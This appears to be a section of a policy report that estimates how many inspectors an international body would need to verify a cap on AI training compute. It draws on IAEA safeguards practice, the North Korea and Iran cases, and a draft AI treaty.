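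Simpler evidence, such as power use, can narrow the search. Power use could show that chips were busy, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it would probably be difficult to use it to tell kinds of work apart if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the owner's code would help because inspectors could learn the declared work's usual pattern of power use.

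A technician with a scanner and a few weeks of training could do most of the counting. Someone reviewing workload records has to understand how engineers train large models, recognize implausible explanations and know which follow-up questions to ask. Much of that review could happen at headquarters if the owner allowed the data to leave the site. The work would then not count toward inspection person-days, but the cap body would still have to employ the reviewers.

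### Person-days per visit

The next table estimates the person-days needed for one routine visit to a site in each of the three size groups used in earlier sections. It assumes that inspectors trust their instruments and visit once, twice and four times a year, respectively. The chip checks use the 95% level and take two minutes per chip. For the network, inspectors spend five minutes on each sampled group of 128 chips, plus up to a day on the meters. At the largest sites they check 159 of 508 groups, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a change that affects eight groups, or about 1,000 chips.

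The lower figure for the workload records assumes that software does the comparison and leaves a person to examine a tenth of the samples, at half an hour each. The higher figure assumes that a person spends ten minutes on every sample. The other times are estimates based on judgment.

| Step | 50 chips | 3,000 chips | 65,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records and walk through the site | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
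| Check chips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Check seals and cameras | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Examine network and power | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Review workload records | 0 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 3.8 to 12.7 |
| **Person-days per visit** | **About 1** | **3 to 4** | **15 to 24** |
| **Person-days per year** | **About 1** | **6 to 8** | **60 to 96** |

The smallest sites need no workload review, because 50 chips can't perform 700,000 chip-hours in a year. A visit would still take two person-days, since inspectors would probably travel in pairs and the IAEA counts any part of a day as a whole one. A medium-sized site would take close to the IAEA's average of two to four person-days per visit.

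Inspecting one of the largest sites would take 60 to 96 person-days a year, which is above the ceiling for a nuclear reactor but far below the ceiling for a plutonium plant, which is at least 450. This assumes that inspectors have instruments they can trust. Otherwise they would have to stay on site continuously, and staffing a single post would take more than 900 person-days a year, not counting the time needed to check chips.

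The estimate for large sites is most sensitive to the chip checks and the workload review. If inspectors had to open a server for every chip check, at 20 minutes each, the checks would take 25 person-days instead of 2.5, more than doubling the person-days needed for the shorter version of the visit. Better software for reviewing workloads would lower the estimate, but at most by the 4 to 13 person-days that the review takes.

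The first visit to any site would take longer. Inspectors would have to verify the building's layout, install cameras and seals, and test a register that the owner may have compiled in a hurry. If the first sample turned up many errors, they would have to draw another, and in the worst case count every chip. At two minutes a chip, a full count of 65,000 chips would take about 270 person-days, or nearly three working weeks for a team of 20.

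## What inspectors may enter, and what happens when they are refused

IAEA inspectors often can't enter every room they need to see, though the person-day estimates assume they can. On a routine inspection, they may go only to agreed points in a declared plant. On a special inspection, they can go to other places, but only if the state agrees. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol lets them into many more places, usually at a day's notice. A compute cap would need stronger access rights than these, and states might still refuse to honor them, as North Korea and Iran have done with the IAEA.

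### Routine and special inspections

When a comprehensive safeguards agreement takes effect, inspectors first verify the state's initial report on its nuclear material. While doing so, they may enter any location where the report or their own visits indicate there is material. The state and the IAEA then agree on "strategic points" in each plant, where inspectors can measure, count or watch enough to account for the material. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model text, routine inspectors have access only to these points and to the records.

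A similar list for a data center might include the entrances, the power meters and the halls with registered chips. It would not cover a locked storeroom, so an owner could hide extra racks there from inspectors on a routine visit. Inspectors would need broader access rights to check supposedly empty rooms.

States get a week's notice of most routine inspections and at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive sites. The agency may make some of these visits unannounced, but whenever practicable it must tell the state in advance the general periods when it plans to inspect. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them.

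If the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job, the agency can seek a special inspection, which can exceed the yearly ceiling on person-days or go beyond the strategic points. The agency and the state must consult at once, and only after that may the agency obtain access "in agreement with the State".

A state that disagrees can take the question to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors or to three arbitrators. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator before the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so. In urgent cases the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has started. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use.

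A dispute over uranium can wait for a Board meeting, at some risk, but the owner of a data center with 65,000 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited training run in about 11 hours, before the Board met.

### Complementary access, article by article

The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, after it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while under safeguards. By June 30, 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA.

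Nuclear-weapon states choose which measures of the Additional Protocol to accept. The United States, for example, excludes activities of direct national security significance and associated places.

Article 2 requires the state to declare much more than its nuclear material, including a description of every building on a nuclear site, related research, and factories that make certain equipment. Articles 4 to 6 determine where inspectors may go, why, and what they may do there.

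| Place | Permitted reason for access | Main permitted activities |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Selective checks for undeclared material or activities | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Mines, and places with exempted material or certain waste | As above | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records of the material |
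| Closed nuclear facilities | Confirm that the facility is out of use | As on a declared site |
| Declared research sites, equipment factories and similar places | Resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's information | Look around, take samples, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location the agency names | As above | Take environmental samples, and look around only if these do not settle the question |

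Environmental samples are mostly swabs of dust that laboratories test for traces of nuclear material. The right in the last row is the broadest but also the weakest. If the state is unable to provide access to the place the agency wants to sample, it can offer samples from an adjacent place, and inspectors may look around only if the samples don't answer the question. This sequence would be useless for a compute cap because chips shed no dust that would reveal them, so inspectors would have to be able to look around from the start.

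Under *Article 4*, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. The Congressional Research Service (2017) summarizes the rule as also covering locations that the state has not declared. If inspectors are already on a site for another visit, they need to give only two hours' notice to see any other building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must request access in writing and explain its reasons. Access takes place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, which would be an odd restriction for data centers, which run all night.

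Where the agency has found an inconsistency, it must first let the state explain, unless a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

The same article forbids the agency from verifying the state's wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so the agency cannot, for example, put every declared research laboratory on a yearly schedule. States accepted access to many more places partly because it would be occasional. Anyone estimating staff therefore can't calculate the number of complementary visits from the number of places covered.

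The IAEA made 183 complementary accesses in 2018, about 6% of its 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. In 2017 it made 140 among 2,843. The headline totals for later years combine complementary access with other visits, so the 6% share is an old benchmark. If that share had stayed the same, there would have been about 190 complementary accesses in 2023.

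The protocol also makes it harder for a state to delay by rejecting inspectors. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to propose each inspector by name, nationality and grade, and to wait up to 30 days for the state's answer. Under Article 11 of the protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Article 12 gives the state one month to issue a visa, which must be valid for at least a year and allow several entries. The state can still reject individuals, and if repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency can only refer the matter to the Board.

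### The rights a compute cap would need

The next table compares these rights with the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website ("MIRI's draft"). The middle column is a judgment based on how quickly a violation could happen.

| Right | IAEA | What a compute cap would need | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to declared sites | Agreed points and records | All rooms that could hold chips, at any hour | Continuous on-site verification of chip use |
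| Notice at declared sites | A day to a week, with some unannounced visits | None at the largest sites | None specified |
| Reaching the site | Visa within a month | Arrival within hours | For instance, within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights |
| Monitoring equipment | Own devices where agreed, with protected data transmission | Own cameras and meters, with live data | The agency chooses the methods |
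| Undeclared places | Special inspection, or complementary access with 24 hours' notice | Search for chips, power and cooling equipment | Challenge inspection after a majority vote, with access within 24 hours |
| Checks without suspicion | Selective, mainly at declared locations | Random checks of data centers said to have no AI chips | None outside declared sites |
| Choice of inspectors | State can reject individuals | A state cannot exhaust the pool | Both sides approve the challenge team |
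| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Proof of use without exposing weights or user data | Duties of care, with details left open |
| If verification fails | Report to the Board and Security Council | Chips stop within hours | Chips must be powered off |

The draft goes well beyond IAEA practice at declared sites. Its right to continuous verification is not limited to strategic points or by a yearly ceiling, and the agency can change its methods without negotiating with each state. Access rights are narrower outside those sites, where a challenge inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and the agency may normally conduct at most 20 a year in any one country.

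Conventional data centers would need occasional spot checks, but the draft seems to offer no way to make these without a specific suspicion. Negotiators could add a small annual quota of random visits, separate from challenge inspections so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

Inspectors also need early notice of new sites. The IAEA originally required states to submit a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. The 14 days' notice of chip transfers in MIRI's draft is enough time to send someone to watch but probably too little to plan cameras and meters for a campus of eight buildings. A rule like modified Code 3.1 would give the cap body a year or more of notice.

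### Keeping secrets from inspectors

A data center holds several kinds of secrets. Competitors would like to know how a company trains its models and arranges its machines. The model weights are even more valuable, because anyone who copies them has the model. The same chips process users' conversations and business records, and some sites do work for armed forces or intelligence services.

The IAEA uses managed access for sensitive places, under Article 7 of the protocol. A state can ask for special arrangements to protect commercial secrets, information that would help others build nuclear weapons, or the security of the site. It might cover a control panel or take inspectors along a particular route. But the arrangements must still let inspectors do what is necessary to establish that nothing undeclared is there, including resolving the question that prompted the visit. The state can tell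 the agency in advance where it expects to want such limits, which helps avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors can also examine especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. The agency must run a confidentiality regime that covers employment conditions and procedures for suspected leaks, and its Board periodically reviews it.

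MIRI's draft is more intrusive on this point than the IAEA's rules. For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the state would have to submit all the training code beforehand and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with logs of who looked at it and protection against copying. The state would also hand over checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on request, including the final one.

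This would make the agency a target for spies. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A theft from the agency could spread the models that states had agreed to control. The draft requires "robust security practices" but does not specify where the checkpoints would be stored. Following the INFCIRC/153 rule on sensitive designs, inspectors could test a checkpoint on a locked machine at the owner's site and leave with only the results.

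Inspectors can do most checks of chip use without seeing content. Power readings, network traffic totals and the list of jobs do not reveal what users typed. Rerunning declared work is the exception, because inspectors need users' questions to reproduce a chatbot's answers. A note to *Article VII* acknowledges that states will want the verifying body to see only what it needs, and mentions military secrets and user data. It calls for secure, narrowly scoped methods but does not specify them.

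Military sites are the hardest case for access. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The agency must agree to the reporting arrangements, but it has no right to approve the activity or learn classified details about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

A similar exemption would defeat a compute cap. An exempt military cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in three days, on the same chips it used for permitted work the day before. MIRI's draft has no military exemption, but the agency could adapt its methods to sensitive sites, for instance by relying on limits on how chips are connected. Inspectors would then check cables and power meters without needing to see the data. It is uncertain whether the United States or China would admit foreign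 inspectors even on those terms.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated several rounds of separation over several years. American satellite images also showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from undeclared work.

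In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of the two places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The Board backed the request, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

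North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program. The agency never got its special inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, but had to leave again in 2009. IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return if North Korea asks as one of the agency's goals.

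The inspectors succeeded in a narrow sense. A handful of people with ordinary access found a discrepancy within months, and governments could infer from the refusal that something was probably wrong. This led to a freeze that lasted several years. The IAEA also learned how damaging it is to demand a special inspection from a state that is willing to withdraw, and it does not appear to have tried one against a state's wishes since.

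### Iran since June 2025

Iran began applying its Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016, without having ratified it. While it did so, inspectors found uranium traces at places Iran had not declared. The IAEA (2023) names Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan", with dates in 2019 and 2020. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the agency has had no complementary access in Iran since. Iran also stopped providing early designs for new plants, and it used its right under its agreement to withdraw its acceptance of some experienced inspectors.

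On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over the undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

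Inspectors seemed to be regaining access in late 2025. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. By November, inspectors had visited many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, according to the IAEA (2025). Then the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026, Iran said normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued. At the end of that month, the United States and Israel attacked again.

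The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how little access inspectors had left by June. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. In the period covered, inspectors spent three days at the Bushehr power plant, which counts as three of the 22 facilities, and visited nothing else. They did not see ten other facilities that were also undamaged in the 2025 attacks. Damage cannot explain that, though Iran's argument about safety might. The agency does not know exactly where one of the declared enrichment plants is, because it had to cancel its first visit when the war began.

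The main worry is Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the material is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it can't check. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026) that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the damaged sites, which means they can no longer connect what they last measured to what is there now.

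The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 9, 2026. ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three earlier times when the Board put off the decision. The vote was 23 to 3. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any binding measure in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

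In its November report, the agency encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It repeated that it could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Murphy (2026) reported on November 19, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, that Grossi had told the Board that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the last quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors away.

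Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. He has a point about the sequence, since inspectors were working at the enrichment plants until the bombing began. But Iran had already curtailed their access in 2021, and the attacks do not explain why it has failed to report where the uranium is.

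Almost 15 months passed between the finding of non-compliance and the report to the Security Council. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete 15 prohibited training runs, one after another.

The Iranian case also casts doubt on the last resort in MIRI's draft. Article XII would let states respond to a serious violation with "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. In Iran, military action damaged the enrichment plants but ended the inspections used to track the uranium. An attack on a data center might also leave nobody sure how many chips had survived or where the owner had taken them.

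The comparison is not exact, because uranium can sit in a tunnel for years and stay just as dangerous, whereas chips are useless without a lot of electricity and cooling. Destroying a substation would interrupt a training run at once. Even so, a government that feared bombing would have a reason to hide its chips and to refuse inspectors, whose reports could help an attacker choose targets.

### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

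The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger inspection right than the IAEA has in its special inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member appears to have ever used this right.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. A government that makes an accusation risks retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. The researchers therefore propose that certain anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. A monitoring network would look for these anomalies in data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services.

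Under MIRI's draft, the agency's own analysts can bring a case to the executive council, so an inspection need not start with a government's request. The draft also encourages insiders to come forward by offering them and their families asylum. But a majority of the council must then approve the inspection. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and none has a veto. If eight members voted no or stayed away from the vote, there would be no inspection. If the council used the chemical weapons rule instead, it would take 12 votes to stop one.

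The vote also takes time. If a state raises a concern through the draft's dispute procedure, the other state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. A site with 65,000 H100-equivalents could complete 11 runs in those five days. Once the agency calls for an inspection, the inspected state has another 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

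The search matters more than the delay before it. The owner of a secret cluster could erase its records in minutes, but that would help little. An undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation, so inspectors would only have to find the chips. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers, which are hard to move past a watched gate.

Automatic triggers can produce false alarms. Suppose a monitoring network watches 1,000 data centers that claim to have no AI chips, and each sets off a false alarm once in ten years on average. The inspectorate would face 100 unnecessary inspections a year. More than half of the world's hyperscale capacity is in the United States, so perhaps 55 of them would be there, well above the draft's limit of 20. States would have to raise the limit, or analysts would have to dismiss most alarms without an inspection, which would bring back some of the discretion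 that the triggers are meant to remove. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognize that the triggers still need to be calibrated.

Automatic triggers would probably still be an improvement, because experience with chemical weapons suggests that governments will not start enough inspections themselves. However, a state could refuse to let inspectors in even when an inspection is triggered automatically.

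### What more inspectors can do about a refusal

Doubling the IAEA's staff would not give it any more access to Iran's enrichment plants. The four Western governments say inspectors have been ready to return for a long time. More inspectors would also not help at a data center whose owner refused them entry with the government's support.

Extra staff would help more modestly, by making it harder for a state to obstruct the inspectorate by rejecting individual inspectors. MIRI's draft requires both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the team. If each state independently accepted 60% of the inspectors, only 36% would be acceptable to both, and the agency would need about 17 qualified people to form a team of six. If the two states were the United States and China, the share acceptable to both could be much lower.

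More frequent visits also expose a refusal sooner. An owner who expects inspectors once a year can avoid a confrontation for months. If inspectors are permanently on site, an owner who wants to hide something has to expel them, which everyone will know about the same day.

Inspectors' workload would rise sharply after a refusal ended, because they would have to re-establish what was at every site they had been unable to visit. Counting every chip at a site with 65,000 chips takes about 270 person-days, so recounting 100 such sites would take about 27,000 person-days. Random sampling or electronic identity checks could greatly reduce that work, provided the old register was still a useful starting point.

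When inspectors got back in to sites in Iran, they could at least weigh the uranium and compare it with the last inventory. Counting chips after a similar interruption would not show what the chips had been used for while inspectors were shut out. A compute cap can therefore tolerate only much shorter interruptions than nuclear safeguards can.

For this reason, the response to a refusal would have to be nearly automatic. The power-off rule in MIRI's draft presumably applies when a state shuts inspectors out, but that state controls the power. Chips that needed new electronic permission every few days to keep running would stop by default after a refusal. They would have to be secure against the government that houses them, and experts disagree about whether anyone can make such chips at scale. Until such chips exist, satellites and power data could reveal that a site was still running, but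 other governments would have to decide how to respond.

### How many extra visits to expect

After consolidation there might be 480 to 800 large sites. Four routine visits a year to each would make 1,920 to 3,200 visits. If complementary visits made up 6% of the total, as at the IAEA, a first estimate would be roughly 120 to 200 of them a year.

A second estimate starts from MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country. If the United States and China each receive 20 and ten other countries receive four each, there would be 80 challenge inspections. Another 50 random visits would cover about one in 20 of 1,000 conventional data centers, bringing the total to 130. This is close to the first estimate, but both depend on guesses.

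Six people for three and a half days, or 21 person-days, seems reasonable for a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors the same length of time, 84 hours. A random visit to a conventional data center would take two people about a day, since they would only be looking for AI chips.

| | Few leads | Central estimate | Many leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections a year | 20 | 80 | 200 |
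| Random visits a year | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Total visits | 40 | 130 | 300 |
| Person-days | 460 | 1,780 | 4,400 |

In the central estimate, the workload is about the same as for routine visits to 19 to 30 of the largest data centers. This excludes the people who watch the exits during the 24 hours before access. Staffing two posts would add six eight-hour shifts to each inspection, unless officials from a member state did that job.

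Finding hidden clusters depends more on good intelligence than on the number of inspections. If a cluster is hidden in one of 100 equally suspicious buildings in a country, inspecting 20 of them in a year gives a 20% chance of visiting the right one. Intelligence that narrowed the list to 40 would raise the chance to 50% without more inspections. Money for the search might therefore be better spent on analysts than on inspectors.

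Challenge inspections also require people to be available at short notice. If leads arrive at random, three or four of the 80 inspections a year will sometimes fall in the same week. The cap body would have to keep several teams on call, with visas and state approvals already in place, and much of their waiting time would not count as person-days of inspection.

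## Calculating the number of inspectors

A body enforcing a compute cap would need about 800 inspectors if it could trust its monitoring instruments, and about 5,000 if it could not. Both estimates assume that owners have moved their chips into about 480 large data centers. If the smaller inspectorate had the same ratio of analysts, technicians and managers to inspectors as the IAEA, it would have about 2,500 staff in total.

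The calculation combines published figures with assumptions, which the table separates.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sites under IAEA safeguards, 2023 | 1,367 | Sourced |
| IAEA inspectors | 275 | Sourced, from an undated brochure |
| IAEA calendar-days in the field, 2023 | 14,302 | Sourced |
| Share of those days with access to a facility | 60% | Assumed |
| Days with access per IAEA inspector per year | 31 | Calculated, using the assumed 60% |
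| Yearly ceiling for a nuclear reactor | 50 person-days | Sourced |
| Smallest yearly ceiling for a sensitive nuclear plant | 450 person-days | Sourced |
| Large data centers after consolidation | 480 | Assumed, starting from a partial count |
| Inspection per large data center per year | 78 person-days | Assumed (midpoint of 60 to 96) |
| Days with access per cap inspector per year | 50 | Assumed |
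| Hours worked per resident inspector per year | 1,700 | Assumed |
| Visits to undeclared places per year | 2,260 person-days | Assumed |
| Total staff per inspector | 3.1 | Sourced |

The sourced values all come from nuclear inspection, and the values for data centers are estimates. The 50 days with access are slightly above the IAEA's likely range of 25 to 45. Most large data centers seem to be in a few countries, so the cap body could base its inspectors closer to the sites.

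### Scaling up the IAEA

The quickest estimate needs only two of these numbers, because the days cancel out:

**inspectors per site = (days ÷ sites) ÷ (days ÷ inspectors) = inspectors ÷ sites = 275 ÷ 1,367 = 0.20**

At the IAEA's ratio, 1,000 data centers would need about 200 inspectors and 480 would need 97.

Other counts of the IAEA's inspectors change this ratio only modestly. Rounded figures of 280 inspectors and 1,300 sites give 215 inspectors per 1,000 sites, and the 350 inspectors reported by heise online would give 256. Fieldwork per site was nearly the same in 2018 and 2023. In 2018 the IAEA spent 13,612 days in the field, and World Nuclear News reported 1,314 sites that year. That is 10.4 days per site, compared with 10.5 in 2023.

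The ratio is a poor guide to large data centers because they need much more inspection than the average nuclear site. The IAEA inspects each nuclear site for an average of about 6.3 person-days a year, assuming 60% of field days include access. A data center with 65,000 H100-equivalents would need about 78.

### Four levels of inspection

The next table applies four levels of inspection to three round numbers of sites. The first three rows are for inspectors who travel as much as the IAEA's and have 31 days a year with access. The last row is for inspectors who live near the site.

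| Level of inspection | Person-days per site per year | 100 sites | 1,000 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA average | 6.3 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ceiling for a reactor | 50 | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Smallest ceiling for a sensitive plant | 450 | 1,450 | 14,500 | 145,000 |
| Two-person post staffed at all hours | 2,190 | 1,030 | 10,300 | 103,000 |

If each inspector had 50 days with access instead of 31, then 1,000 sites would need 1,000 inspectors at the reactor ceiling and 9,000 at the ceiling for a sensitive plant.

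The last row comes from a shift calculation. A year has 8,760 hours. Someone with a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them, and about 1,700 are left after six weeks of leave, ten public holidays and a week and a half of sickness. Each position therefore takes:

**8,760 ÷ 1,700 = 5.15 people**

Keeping two people on duty at a post takes a staff of 10.3. One person could watch the monitors while the other checked an alarm or counted chips. The proposal by Scher and colleagues also requires at least two people to approve a medium-sized training run. Overlapping the shifts by half an hour for handovers would raise the staff needed to about 11.

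A permanent post needs fewer inspectors than the arrangement in the row above it, although it provides almost five times as many person-days, because its inspectors don't have to fly in. An inspector living nearby can work more than 200 shifts a year, while one who flies in has perhaps 31 days with access. Staffing the same two-person post with inspectors who travel as the IAEA's do would take about 71 people per site.

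Resident inspectors would also reduce the number of people needed for the third row from 14,500 to 2,250, because each would have 200 days of access. They could provide 450 person-days at each of the 1,000 sites, enough for two people to be there on most working days, but nobody would be there at night or on weekends. An owner of 65,000 H100-equivalents could still complete a prohibited run between Friday evening and Monday morning.

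### Using the real site counts

The number of sites depends on whether owners have to consolidate their chips, and the level of inspection depends on whether inspectors trust the cameras, meters and seals. The next table combines the number of sites with the level of inspection, using 50 days of access per inspector for visits and 10.3 people for each permanent post.

| Sites covered | Number of sites | Inspectors with trusted instruments | Inspectors without them |
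|---|---|---|---|
| Only those above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 400 | 620 | 4,100 |
| All chips, in existing large sites and new ones of 50,000 | 480 | 750 | 4,900 |
| All chips, in existing large sites and new ones of 10,000 | 800 | 1,250 | 8,200 |
| All chips, where they are now | 21,400 | 1,560 | 7,700 |

The third row's figure for trusted instruments is probably too high, because it is based on 78 person-days for every site, and a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take less. With trusted instruments, the last row's figure is based on 78 person-days for each large site, 7 for each medium one and 2 for each small one. Without them, it is based on permanent posts at the large sites, 50 one-day visits a year by a pair of inspectors at each medium site, and two such visits a year at each small site.

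With trusted instruments, covering 21,400 places would take only about twice as many inspectors as covering 480. About half of their time would go to clusters that hold roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. The actual number of inspectors needed would be higher, because inspectors who had to travel to a different server room every day would struggle to get 50 days of access a year.

Without trusted instruments, consolidation could increase the number of inspectors needed. Moving all the chips into 800 sites would require 8,200 inspectors, more than the 7,700 needed if the chips stayed where they were, because all 800 sites would need a permanent post. Negotiators who want to save staff should ask for a few very large facilities rather than many medium-sized ones, or delay consolidation until the instruments are ready.

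In its first years, the inspectorate would need more people than the table shows for any case with trusted instruments. Counting 30 million chips once, at two minutes each, would take 125,000 person-days, or 2,500 inspectors for a year. The real number of chips is lower, because the 30 million are H100-equivalents and newer chips count as several each. Sampling would avoid most of that work, but only if the owners' registers were accurate enough to sample from.

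Moving the small clusters would increase the number of inspectors needed. If owners moved 20,000 clusters over two years, and two inspectors spent a day at one move in four, the work would occupy 100 inspectors for the full two years.

### Adding visits to undeclared places

The central estimate for undeclared places is 80 challenge inspections and 50 random visits a year, which take 1,780 person-days. Guarding two exits for the 24 hours before each challenge inspection adds 480, for a total of 2,260. At 50 days per inspector, that is 45 people, though fewer if member states provide the guards. The total for 480 sites with trusted instruments then becomes:

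**(480 × 78 + 2,260) ÷ 50 = 794 inspectors**

The 45 are about 6% of the total, close to complementary access's share of the IAEA's visits in 2018. The match is weak support because the IAEA's figure counts visits rather than days, and many complementary accesses are probably short additions to an inspection that was happening anyway.

These inspectors also have to be available when needed. Four teams of six on call would need 24 people. If only 36% of inspectors were acceptable to both states, as in the previous section's example, the cap body would need a pool of about 80 to have roughly a 90% chance of filling all four teams. An inspectorate of 800 could draw that pool from its routine inspectors and call them away when necessary. One built on the IAEA's ratio would have only 97 inspectors for the same 480 sites, and keeping 80 of them ready to leave would disrupt its other work.

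### Analysts, technicians and managers

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards had 848 staff in 2023, or 3.1 for every inspector. The IAEA's rounder figures of 870 staff and 275 inspectors give a ratio of 3.2. At the lower ratio, an organization with 794 inspectors would have about 2,500 staff, including about 1,700 who are not inspectors.

The ratio leaves out considerable help from member states. The department sends samples to its own laboratory and to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's 2025 report. Member states also support more than 60 training-related tasks. A new organization without such partners would have to hire more people or pay contractors.

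In other ways a cap body could need fewer staff. It would not need to test dust or uranium, although it would need engineers to maintain meters and a secure computing cluster to rerun declared work. The IAEA assesses almost every country, while most AI chips are in a few. These differences could raise or lower the ratio, and there is not yet a good basis for choosing a different one.

How the cap body divides the work may matter more. Reviewing workload records takes about 8 of the 19.5 person-days in a visit to a large site, or nearly 16,000 person-days a year across 480 sites. Doing this on site would take about 320 inspectors. About 80 analysts at headquarters could do the same work, because they do not travel and could each spend 200 days a year on it. Moving the work there would reduce the number of inspectors to under 500, but owners would have to let the records leave the building.

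The ratio overstates the staff needed for permanent posts. Multiplying 5,000 inspectors by 3.1 gives 15,500 staff, but watching a site around the clock does not produce five or six times as much data for analysts. If the support staff stayed at 1,700, the total would be 6,700. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, since resident inspectors need supervisors, housing and security.

### Which inputs matter most

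The next table shows how changing each input alone affects the central estimate of 794 inspectors, and ranks the inputs by the size of that effect.

| Input | Central value | Values tested | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring between visits | Trusted instruments | Two-person post at every site | 800 to 5,000 |
| Days with access per inspector | 50 | 25 to 100 | 400 to 1,590 |
| Number of large sites | 480 | 240 to 960 | 420 to 1,540 |
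| Person-days per site per year | 78 | 60 to 168 | 620 to 1,660 |
| Visits per site per year | 4 | 2 to 12 | 630 to 1,460 |
| Person-days at undeclared places | 2,260 | 580 to 5,600 | 760 to 860 |

Trust in the instruments has by far the largest effect on the headcount, and it is the input that spending before a treaty could change most directly. If greater trust allowed the cap body to replace a two-person post with a single position, the headcount would be about 2,500.

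The figure of 168 person-days applies if inspectors have to open a server for every chip they check. Tripling the number of visits does not triple the number of inspectors needed, because the yearly samples of chips and workload records stay about the same size. Inspectors repeat only the walk through the site and the checks of seals, network and power in full on each visit.

Undeclared places barely affect the number of inspectors, but they could matter a great deal for whether the cap works.

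Testing one input at a time understates the estimate's uncertainty. If the number of sites, the person-days per site and the days with access could each independently be wrong by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3) instead of 8, because some of the errors would offset each other. With trusted instruments, that gives a range of roughly 240 to 2,600 inspectors.

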